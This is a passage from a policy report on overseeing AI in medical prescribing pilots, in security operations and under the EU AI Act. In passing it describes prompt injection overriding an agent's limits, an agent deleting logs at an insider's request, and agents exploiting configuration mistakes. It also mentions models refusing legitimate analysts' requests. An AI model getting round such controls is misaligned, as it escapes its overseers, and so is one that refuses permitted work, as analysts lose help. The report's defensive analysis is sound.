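This does not mean that 65 patients would come to harm, since two physicians might also disagree about whether a renewal needs a fresh blood test. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah now expects companies in its pilots to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of how often people disagree with each other. That comparison would make the 9% much easier to interpret.

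The 91% could also be too favorable. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes, and the sample was small. They also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might have seen nothing wrong. The state has begun an independent review, which could address the conflict of interest. To find symptoms the software missed, the review would need to contact patients or consult their medical records.

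Access to those records is in dispute. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the record kept by the patient's usual clinic. That record could supply some of the laboratory results that reviewers found missing.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

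Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company's founders co-wrote that study. The 91% figure, despite its flaws, is more relevant because urgent care is a different task from the one in the pilot.

### A physician's name on the prescription

Utah addresses liability by keeping a physician's name on every prescription. According to the office's published answers, patients can still sue, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself.

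The office also says that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians have not changed. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The division has therefore given up some of its power to discipline that clinician, though a harmed patient can still sue.

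The reason for that promise is that a physician who never saw a renewal could not have stopped it, and by the standard Sterz and colleagues propose, blaming that physician would be unfair. But then the physician's name offers the patient little protection beyond showing whom to contact. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's own accountability if an AI error injures someone.

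### What a staged release can reveal

Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI starts new treatments. Since October 5, 2026, adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne have been able to scan their faces with an app, answer medical questions and receive a prescription for one of eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, and requires Nolla to report adverse events within 24 hours.

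Physician review decreases in stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Nolla met with the licensing board before the launch, and the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

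If an error affects a share p of patients, and a physician reviews n patients and recognizes the error whenever it occurs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Patients reviewed | Error in 1 of 100 patients | Error in 1 of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Physicians have a fair chance of seeing a common error in the first 100 reviews, but they probably won't see a rare one. By the 500th patient, they will almost certainly have seen the common error, but more likely than not they still won't have seen an error that affects one patient in 1,000. Even if they saw no errors in 500 patients, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 170, by the rule of thumb used earlier for the Kenyan trial.

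These figures are optimistic because reviewers miss errors. If a physician recognizes only half of the errors, the chance of noticing the rare error within 500 patients falls from 39% to 22%, and the chance of noticing the common one within the first 100 falls from 63% to 39%.

The second-stage review can also reveal errors without preventing them. An error that affects 1 patient in 100 would reach about four of the 400 patients before anyone reviewed their prescriptions, and those patients might use the wrong cream for a week.

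In the last stage, physicians never review most errors. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 new patients a month and a physician checks 100 of them. Over a year, an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would reach about 12 people, and the physician would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one of those cases. Checking weekly instead of monthly would reveal an error sooner, but the chance of finding it depends on how many prescriptions the physician checks.

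Nolla has other ways to find problems. Patients check in every week, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the company says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. The weekly check-ins should show if a cream burns or doesn't work, but they are less likely to reveal that a rash was never acne.

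Five hundred reviews may be enough for these drugs. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objects to any use of AI to practice medicine alone and doubts that it can meet the standards required of doctors. Utah's stated rule is to be more cautious when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo, which is similar to the reasoning behind the FDA's grid.

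Doctronic's stages do not follow that rule closely. At first, physicians were to approve renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients. With about 190 drugs on the list, that is fewer than two patients per drug on average, and some drugs might have had none. The state has since changed the requirement to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, after which the office must still approve the move to the next stage. This is a clear improvement. It gives a 92% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100 prescriptions, but only a 22% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000. The threshold is the same for every group, although the list includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

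## What security teams need before an AI may act

In Utah, state officials decide when a prescribing AI may stop waiting for a physician's approval. In security, the organization that runs an AI agent usually decides when the agent may act without approval. Waiting may give an attacker time to steal data, but an agent that acts too readily may shut down the systems it should protect.

### Few checks before sale, more duties afterward

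No US regulator reviews defensive security software before sale the way the FDA reviews medical devices. Federal agencies can set conditions as customers, and a cloud service generally needs a security authorization under a program called FedRAMP before they may use it. FedRAMP assessors check how well the service protects itself and the government's data, but not how many attacks its AI misses.

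The EU comes closer to premarket review. From December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to meet security requirements, and an outside body will have to assess certain products, including firewalls and intrusion detection systems. These requirements also concern the product's own security, so a detector could probably pass and still miss many attacks. The EU's AI Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its high-risk category for critical infrastructure.

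The closest thing to a US standard for defensive AI is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. For defense, it recommends that people review the AI's findings and that organizations decide in advance when to roll back an AI component. The profile is voluntary. Comments closed in January 2026, but in November NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

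Although the profile is voluntary, a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

Official advice is stricter for the computers that run power plants, waterworks and factories. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by agencies from seven countries, says that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. It also advises operators to limit AI control without a person involved, and to keep a way of returning to ordinary automation or manual control. The American Hospital Association (2025) recommends this voluntary guidance for AI in hospitals' energy control, ventilation and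 life-safety systems.

The binding duties fall on organizations that run important systems, and most of these duties don't depend on whether AI is involved. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems, and holds them responsible even when they rely on an outside supplier. Mandatory US standards for the power grid require operators to test certain changes to their most critical systems before putting those changes into use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. One covers which security updates to install first, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

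A bank therefore can't excuse an outage by saying its AI agent caused it. But these rules don't cap how many attacks an agent may miss or how many employees it may wrongly lock out, so the bank has to set those limits itself.

### A suspicious login at two in the morning

In an invented case, someone logs in to a hospital's network at 2 a.m. as a billing clerk, from a country where the clerk has never worked, and starts copying files from a server that also runs the appointment system. The hospital's AI agent detects signs that the account may have been stolen and has four options.

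| Option | Cost of delay if the account is stolen | Cost of error if the clerk is traveling | Can the hospital undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The intruder keeps copying files | Almost none | It can act later, but can't recall stolen files |
| Ask an analyst | The intruder has until the analyst replies | A few minutes of the analyst's time | As above |
| Suspend the account | Very little, if the agent also ends open sessions | The clerk can't work until someone restores access | Yes, within minutes |
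| Isolate the server | Very little, even if the intruder has other accounts | Nobody can use the appointment system | Reconnecting is quick, but missed appointments stay missed |

How long the hospital can wait depends on what it wants to prevent. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that uses LLMs to automate attacks. Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. An analyst who replies after an hour would probably be too late to protect the clerk's files, but might still save the rest of the network. That delay is realistic, since the security researcher Florian Roth says in Help Net Security's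 *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a working system offline takes an hour.

A simple calculation shows when the agent should act without waiting. Let p be the chance that the account is stolen, D the damage that immediate action would prevent, and E the cost of acting by mistake. Acting at once is cheaper on average if

p > E ÷ (D + E).

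Suppose an intruder would do $50,000 of damage before an analyst replied. If wrongly suspending the clerk's account costs $200, the agent should suspend it whenever the chance of theft is above 0.4%. If wrongly isolating the server costs $100,000 in lost appointments, the chance would have to be above 67%. If the agent has already suspended the account, isolating the server prevents less damage, so the threshold is even higher.

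The low suspension threshold of 0.4% calls for some caution, because the agent would lock out 249 innocent employees for every real intruder. Each mistake does little harm, but if the agent locked out dozens of people a night, the hospital would soon turn it off. An attacker could also trigger suspensions on purpose, for example to keep the security staff out of their own systems. The hospital would do better to choose a higher threshold and limit the number of suspensions per hour.

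In this case, a sensible rule would have the agent suspend the clerk's account at once and ask an analyst before isolating the server. The hospital also has to decide what happens if no one answers. Locking the clerk out until morning is a minor inconvenience compared with letting an intruder in, but isolating the server by default could stop appointments.

Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* gives developers a similar rule, based on how easily someone can reverse an action and how much the action affects. An agent may act on its own if the action is narrow and easy to reverse. It needs approval if the action is easy to reverse but has wider effects, or is narrow but hard to reverse. If the action is hard to reverse and has wider effects, the agent should only suggest it and leave a person to carry it out. The document's table has no row for actions that are easy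 to reverse but affect a great many people, such as isolating a hospital's main records server.

### Approval in advance

CISA's alert of November 30, 2026, advises organizations to name the people who may order the containment of an attack. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the agency also wants advance authorization. A human still makes the decision, but earlier. A manager who decides on a weekday afternoon that an AI agent may suspend billing clerks' accounts has more time to think than an analyst woken at 2 a.m., but can't foresee the details of each case. Someone therefore still has to audit how the agent uses its authority.

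Other official advice seems to recommend the opposite. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. They want organizations to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards mature, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Yet Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, expects AI agents to eventually become the best defense against automated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

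The two positions are compatible if the agent's authority is narrow. Suspending an ordinary account for a few hours is arguably a low-risk task, while isolating a server that patients depend on is not. The agencies also advise considering simpler alternatives to agents. A hospital could use the LLM to gather evidence and let a fixed rule decide whether to suspend the account, which would make the decision easier to predict and test.

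### Limits that the agent cannot talk its way past

The rule for the billing clerk works only if the agent cannot isolate the server without approval. Telling it not to is a weak safeguard because an attacker could override the instruction through prompt injection. The software that carries out the action has to enforce the limit, so that an unapproved request to isolate the server fails whatever the agent has concluded.

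The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can change files anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the insider has no authority to order it. An agent that could write only to the folders it needs would have installed the patch but been unable to delete the logs.

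An agent's permissions also need checking at every action. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent relies on an approval it received when it started. An attacker who takes over one of its tools can then use that old approval to reach customer accounts. InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), a Greek report on the guidance, notes that the agencies recommend giving each agent a verified identity and temporary credentials. An attacker who steals temporary credentials has less time to use them.

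An agent may also exceed its limits without an attacker's help. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. A security team could test its controls by asking the agent to isolate a protected server and seeing whether it succeeds.

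### A record, a way back and a trial run

If the agent suspends the clerk by mistake, the hospital needs to find out why. The record should show what the agent saw, concluded and did, including when it chose to do nothing. An agent that can edit this record could erase evidence of its errors, or an attacker could use the agent to erase it. CISA recommends keeping security logs on a separate platform that protects them against tampering. In its control-systems guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate adds that the AI should appear in logs under its own identity. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell its actions from an employee's.

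Rollback has to cover both the agent's actions and the agent itself. A help desk should be able to restore the clerk's access in one step, even if the agent is offline. Megas and colleagues recommend being able to remove a compromised agent's privileges quickly and defining what will trigger a return to an earlier version. The hospital might take away the agent's power to suspend accounts if the help desk reverses more than three suspensions in an hour. This rule would catch an agent that wrongly locks people out, but not one that misses intruders.

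Local testing comes before any of this. The agent can first run without acting, recording what it would have done. If employees log in 10,000 times a day and the agent wrongly suspects one login in 1,000, it would lock out ten people a day, or about 300 a month. A vendor's tests can't predict the number of wrongful lockouts because it depends on how the hospital's staff travel, share computers and work from home. At the university SOC, many of the Companion's doubtful verdicts concerned a service that looked odd but was routine for students there.

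Silent running reveals false alarms more easily than missed attacks, so the team should also stage harmless attacks. The team will have to repeat both tests after updates. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's voluntary *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) calls for healthcare organizations to test third-party AI in a staging environment and validate it again after each update.

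That guide covers threat detection and email security as well as clinical AI, and sorts every tool by how badly its failure could affect patients and operations. This sorting is a good basis for a list of protected systems, which the agent may act on only with a person's approval. A hospital's list would include the servers for patient records and laboratory results. It should also include administrators' accounts, because administrators can't correct the agent if it has locked them out.

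In their guidance, the six agencies require human approval for high-impact actions, InfoCom reports. That protects patients only if an authorized person is available at 2 a.m. and can see the original evidence. The phishing trial showed that a reviewer who sees the agent's verdict may accept it without question. In the Strike48 survey, security leaders asked for many of the same safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 53% wanted a full audit trail and 40% wanted a reliable way to undo any action.

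### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a security product caused one of the largest computer failures on record, without an attacker or an AI error. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of the operating system so that it can see and block almost anything on the computer. That morning, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to the data Falcon uses to detect attacks. According to the company, the update called for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing input.

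CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Withdrawing it didn't repair them, because many crashed again each time they started and couldn't download a correction. A technician often had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. At ten minutes per computer, an organization with 5,000 affected computers would need more than 800 hours of work.

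The outage also affected hospitals. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, canceled nonurgent surgery and appointments for the day. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they examined. CrowdStrike disputed the finding, partly because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected systems ran its software. Even if the true number is lower, the outage shows that a failure in security software can delay patients' treatment. The FDA would not have reviewed Falcon as a medical device because its purpose is not medical.

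Testing the update on a small group of computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike ran an automated check, but the check was flawed, and the company released the update to customers without staging it. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over them. Staging slightly delays the newest protection for most computers, which could matter during a fast attack, but a 15-minute delay would have been worthwhile that morning.

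An AI agent with broad permissions could cause similar damage without crashing anything. It might mistake a legitimate software update for an attack and isolate every computer that had installed it. Each decision would look reasonable on its own, so an analyst reviewing them one at a time might not notice the pattern until the whole hospital was offline. Limiting how many computers the agent may isolate per hour would stop it much sooner. The team also needs a way to reconnect computers that doesn't depend on the network they were cut off from.

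### Restricting access to models that can hack

Controls inside a hospital's network can't stop an attacker from using a capable model elsewhere, so some developers also restrict who may use their models. This is difficult because defenders and attackers often need the same help. For example, an analyst checking whether a software flaw has been repaired may ask a model to write code that exploits it, and an attacker could ask for the same code.

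According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI In Cybersecurity*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in some cases exploit them. In April 2026, the company gave an early version only to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI had started a broader program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. It lets security professionals who verify their identity do defensive work that the company's safeguards might otherwise interrupt.

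A developer can also weaken a model's hacking ability during training, for example by leaving out material about attacks. Anthropic said it had experimented with reducing this ability in Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, and it invited security professionals to apply for verified access to that model. Leaving material out makes most sense for models that anyone can download, because users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, but it is harder for them to add knowledge the model never had. The drawback is that the model also lacks this knowledge when a verified analyst uses it.

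Legitimate analysts lose time and help because of these restrictions. Someone who pastes in a malicious script during an attack and asks what it does may get a refusal, because the safeguard can't verify who is asking. A large bank can arrange verified access for its whole team in advance, but a small hospital may discover the problem only during an incident. Security teams should test a model on their usual requests, including those that look suspicious, before relying on it.

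Attackers, meanwhile, can use ARTEX with many AI models, since it has none of its own. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and had no visible guardrails against requests that looked like authorized security testing. Amazon recorded attackers stealing paying customers' access keys to AI models, which also gets around identity checks. ARTEX's developer removed the original code in October, but copies are still spreading.

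Restricting the best models would do little against most of these attacks. Britain's cybersecurity agency says tools like ARTEX mainly exploit easy targets such as default or leaked passwords, which a hospital can fix without AI. The case for restriction is stronger when a model can find flaws that nobody knew about, because defenders who get it first have a chance to repair them. That helps most if they finish before attackers have a model that can find the same flaws.

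## How the EU AI Act treats medical and security AI

The EU's AI Act is one law for AI in every field. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, but its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, so a hospital note-writer and a tool that ranks emergency patients may face very different requirements even if they run on the same LLM. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security.

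### The law after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for a list of sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028, for products.

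Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on countries that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, was also late, and that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The new dates are fixed, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

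A system that is on sale before the date the Act's duties start to apply to it is exempt from them unless its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Selling one unit of that type and model before that date is enough to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that makes triage tools for other buyers therefore has a reason to keep an old design, even if a redesign would make it safer.

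Companies unsure whether their AI system is high-risk can look for a similar product among the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft came out in May, before the Omnibus became law. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Two routes to high-risk status

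The product route covers goods that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The AI Act therefore relies on device law to determine which medical devices are risky. If lawmakers let companies assess more diagnostic software themselves, that software would probably drop out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

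The Omnibus also clarified that a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger people.

The other route is a list of specific uses in eight areas, from hiring to border control. It includes tools that sort emergency patients, as well as safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Makers can exempt a listed system that does only a minor job, such as a preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Ranking patients by their health data would probably count as profiling.

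Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use, though the reviewer's role can help show that a listed system performs only a minor task. In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review its advice. Since reviewers often accept wrong advice, the EU approach seems safer, but it will burden some tools whose users would have caught the mistakes.

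### Four systems under the Act

| System | How the Act sees it | Likely status | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that scores mammograms for cancer risk | A medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | August 2028 |
| Hospital note-writer | Neither a device nor a listed use, if it only records and summarizes | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Emergency triage tool | A medical device if it assesses patients clinically, otherwise a listed use | High-risk | August 2028 or December 2027 |
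| SOC agent at a power company | Outside the list if it is used solely for cybersecurity | Not high-risk, unless it can affect the grid | December 2027 if high-risk |

The mammogram software is the simplest case. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, which require outside assessment. The software is itself the regulated product, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component.

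The closest example to the note-writer in the draft guidelines is software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords. The European Commission leaves this software off the high-risk list because it does not evaluate or classify the calls. A note-writer that only summarizes a visit should also be left off for the same reason. If it also suggests a diagnosis, it may become a medical device. Its status could also change if a vendor combines it with a module that ranks emergency patients. According to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, one module with a listed use can make the entire combined system high-risk.

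The triage tool is high-risk whether or not it is a medical device, and whether or not a person makes the final decision. The draft guidelines give the example of software that analyses emergency calls and helps the call-taker judge how severe each case is. It may pick out the same keywords as the transcription tool, but it uses them to sort callers. A system that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures can be exempt because it presents facts without ranking anyone.

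Under these dates, a tool that ranks emergency patients without any clinical assessment will, oddly, face the duties eight months earlier than one that also makes a diagnosis.

### When a security agent can shut down equipment

The status of the power company's agent depends on Recital 55 of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. It excludes "components intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

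The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of software that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks. The software alerts security staff to possible intrusions and runs independently of the systems that control the physical grid, so it is not high-risk. If it misses an attack, a blackout could follow, but the attacker would have caused it. The draft guidelines also exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties.

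The exclusion is harder to apply if the agent can disconnect a computer that operates the switches in a substation. An agent that mistakes maintenance work for an attack could then disrupt the grid.

Deciding when grid equipment should go out of service is part of running the grid, though a vendor could argue that the agent's purpose is solely cybersecurity because it disconnects equipment only to stop intruders. The European Commission treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown procedures. An agent that carries out the shutdown has more influence than software that only informs the decision.

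The Omnibus strengthens the case for classifying such an agent as high-risk. A new paragraph, Article 6(1b), classifies an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, with no exception for cybersecurity. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but not to override them. However, a court could read the paragraph narrowly, as limiting only the exemption for convenience and efficiency software.

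In other examples, however, the Commission does not consider anomaly detection high-risk when a human operator checks the results to improve a decision, a case that is hard to distinguish from the shutdown example. It also excludes a forecasting tool whose errors could affect grid stability, because the link to harm is indirect. The most sensible reading is probably that an agent is high-risk if it can act on control equipment in ways that could hurt people, and not if it can only raise alerts. A vendor can avoid the doubt by giving the agent no access to control systems.

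Even then, the duties depend on who uses the agent. Under the draft guidelines, a safety component is high-risk by this route only if a member state has formally identified the company using it as critical. The same agent would not qualify at a small supplier without that status.

A power company could also buy an agent that only sends alerts and later allow it to disconnect equipment. This changes the agent's purpose, so the company may take on the maker's legal duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor then has to share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. Vendors have an obvious reason to specify this for every product. If a vendor does, the power company would have to prove that software it did not build is safe, with no right to the vendor's documents.

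The Act treats hospitals even less consistently. They are not on its list of critical infrastructure, so an agent that can isolate a hospital's appointment server is not high-risk by that route, even though a mistake could delay treatment. Yet the European Commission reads Recital 55's exclusion of cybersecurity components as applying only to critical infrastructure, so such a component can still be a safety component inside a medical device. For example, AI that guards an infusion pump against tampering, and might block a nurse's genuine change of dose, could be high-risk even though the agent guarding the hospital's whole network is not.

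### What Article 14 requires of makers and users

The same text of Article 14, on human oversight, applies to AI that reads mammograms and AI that triages emergency patients. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so the article can require much more of one product than of another. The maker builds some measures into the system and specifies others for the organization that uses it to carry out.

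Article 26 also requires users of AI systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus did not change this article or Article 14, which lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The table gives examples of what each could mean for an emergency triage tool.

| Overseers must be able to | The maker could | The hospital could |
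|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Report how accurate it is for different groups of patients | Train nurses on its weak points and give them time to monitor it |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Warn about this and hide the ranking until the nurse has recorded a view | Track how often nurses overrule wrong rankings |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explain what an urgency score does and does not measure | Check that nurses understand the score |
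| Ignore, override or reverse its output | Let nurses move a patient up the queue | Give nurses the authority to do so without asking |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Provide a stop control that preserves the queue | Keep a manual triage procedure ready |

The Act requires the maker to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but nobody has to show that overseers resist it. A maker could display a warning and argue that it had complied, even if nurses kept accepting wrong rankings. Even physicians with 20 hours of AI training scored worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors.

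The general requirement that oversight be effective could demand more, depending on what "effective" means. Gaube and colleagues describe three standards. The least strict is that people can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next is that they catch its errors, and the strictest is that people and AI together do better than either alone. Under the first standard, a nurse who can switch to manual triage might be enough. If regulators expected nurses to catch errors, they could ask for a trial with planted mistakes.

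Article 14 also barely addresses overseers' incentives. A hospital that judges nurses by how fast the queue moves gives them a reason not to overrule the tool. The hospital's duty to support its overseers might cover this, though the Act doesn't state it explicitly.

Gaube and colleagues want oversight in layers because people watching individual cases can easily miss a slow decline in accuracy. For example, a radiologist would correct a single report, the system's developers would watch for deterioration across many cases, and a compliance officer could order retraining. The Act handles most of this longer-term work through separate duties, which require makers to monitor their systems after sale and users to report risks to the makers.

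### The dispute over medical devices

Medical device makers object to being regulated twice. EU device law already requires them to manage risks, run a quality system, produce clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale, and the AI Act adds its own requirements on some of the same subjects. They argue that repeating this work raises costs and delays useful products without making patients safer.

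Lawmakers accepted a similar argument for machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the Act's product list, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where most do not. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

Under the amended Act, one assessment covers both laws, so "double regulation" does not mean two separate approvals. A device maker can also add the AI requirements to its existing quality system. A shortage of assessors is a more serious worry. The outside bodies that now assess devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, and if few receive it in time, device makers could face a queue.

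Patient and consumer groups object to weakening the Act. They argue that general device law does not fully address problems specific to AI, and that any exemption would leave patients less protected. In the Omnibus, the European Union describes the AI Act as a complement to product law that addresses bias, unpredictable behavior, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency. The postponement has already delayed these added protections for patients until August 2028.

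As a compromise, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit for products whose own laws give equal or better protection. Comparing the laws one duty at a time is better than exempting all medical devices, because the overlap varies by duty. The AI Act's risk management requirements, for example, probably have a lot in common with those in medical device law.

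The Commission may also limit the duties in Article 14, but their overlap with device law is less clear. Device law requires makers to reduce the risk of user error. A radiologist who accepts a wrong cancer score may be using the device exactly as instructed, so protection against user error may not cover automation bias.

The dispute is not settled, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would also move medical devices to Section B. The argument over paperwork tends to hide the effect this could have on human oversight in hospitals. The AI Act requirements that machinery law has to reflect do not include Article 26, under which hospitals must assign competent, trained overseers. If device law followed the same arrangement, hospitals would lose that duty unless lawmakers put an equivalent into device law.

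### The uniform layer

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The duties on models, such as the LLMs that many medical and security tools share, are the closest the Act comes to uniform oversight, because they apply whether a model is used to write notes, rank patients or close security alerts. Since August 2025, model developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500.

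The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models are the same in every field, but they are stricter for the most capable models. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm they could cause across society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

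The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer has to assign within the company under the code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This oversight covers how the company manages risk and does not require anyone to check an answer about a particular patient or alert.

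Model documentation can't replace tests of the finished product. It would not show how often a triage tool sends an urgent patient to the back of the queue, or how many attacks a security agent dismisses as harmless. But a product maker can test better if it knows the model's limits and learns when the model changes.

For high-risk systems, the amended Act requires the model's supplier and the product's maker to agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The maker of an ordinary note-writing tool has no right to such an agreement and gets only the general documentation that model developers owe every company building on their models. The FDA has suggested only voluntary filings to deal with makers' need for information about the models they use.

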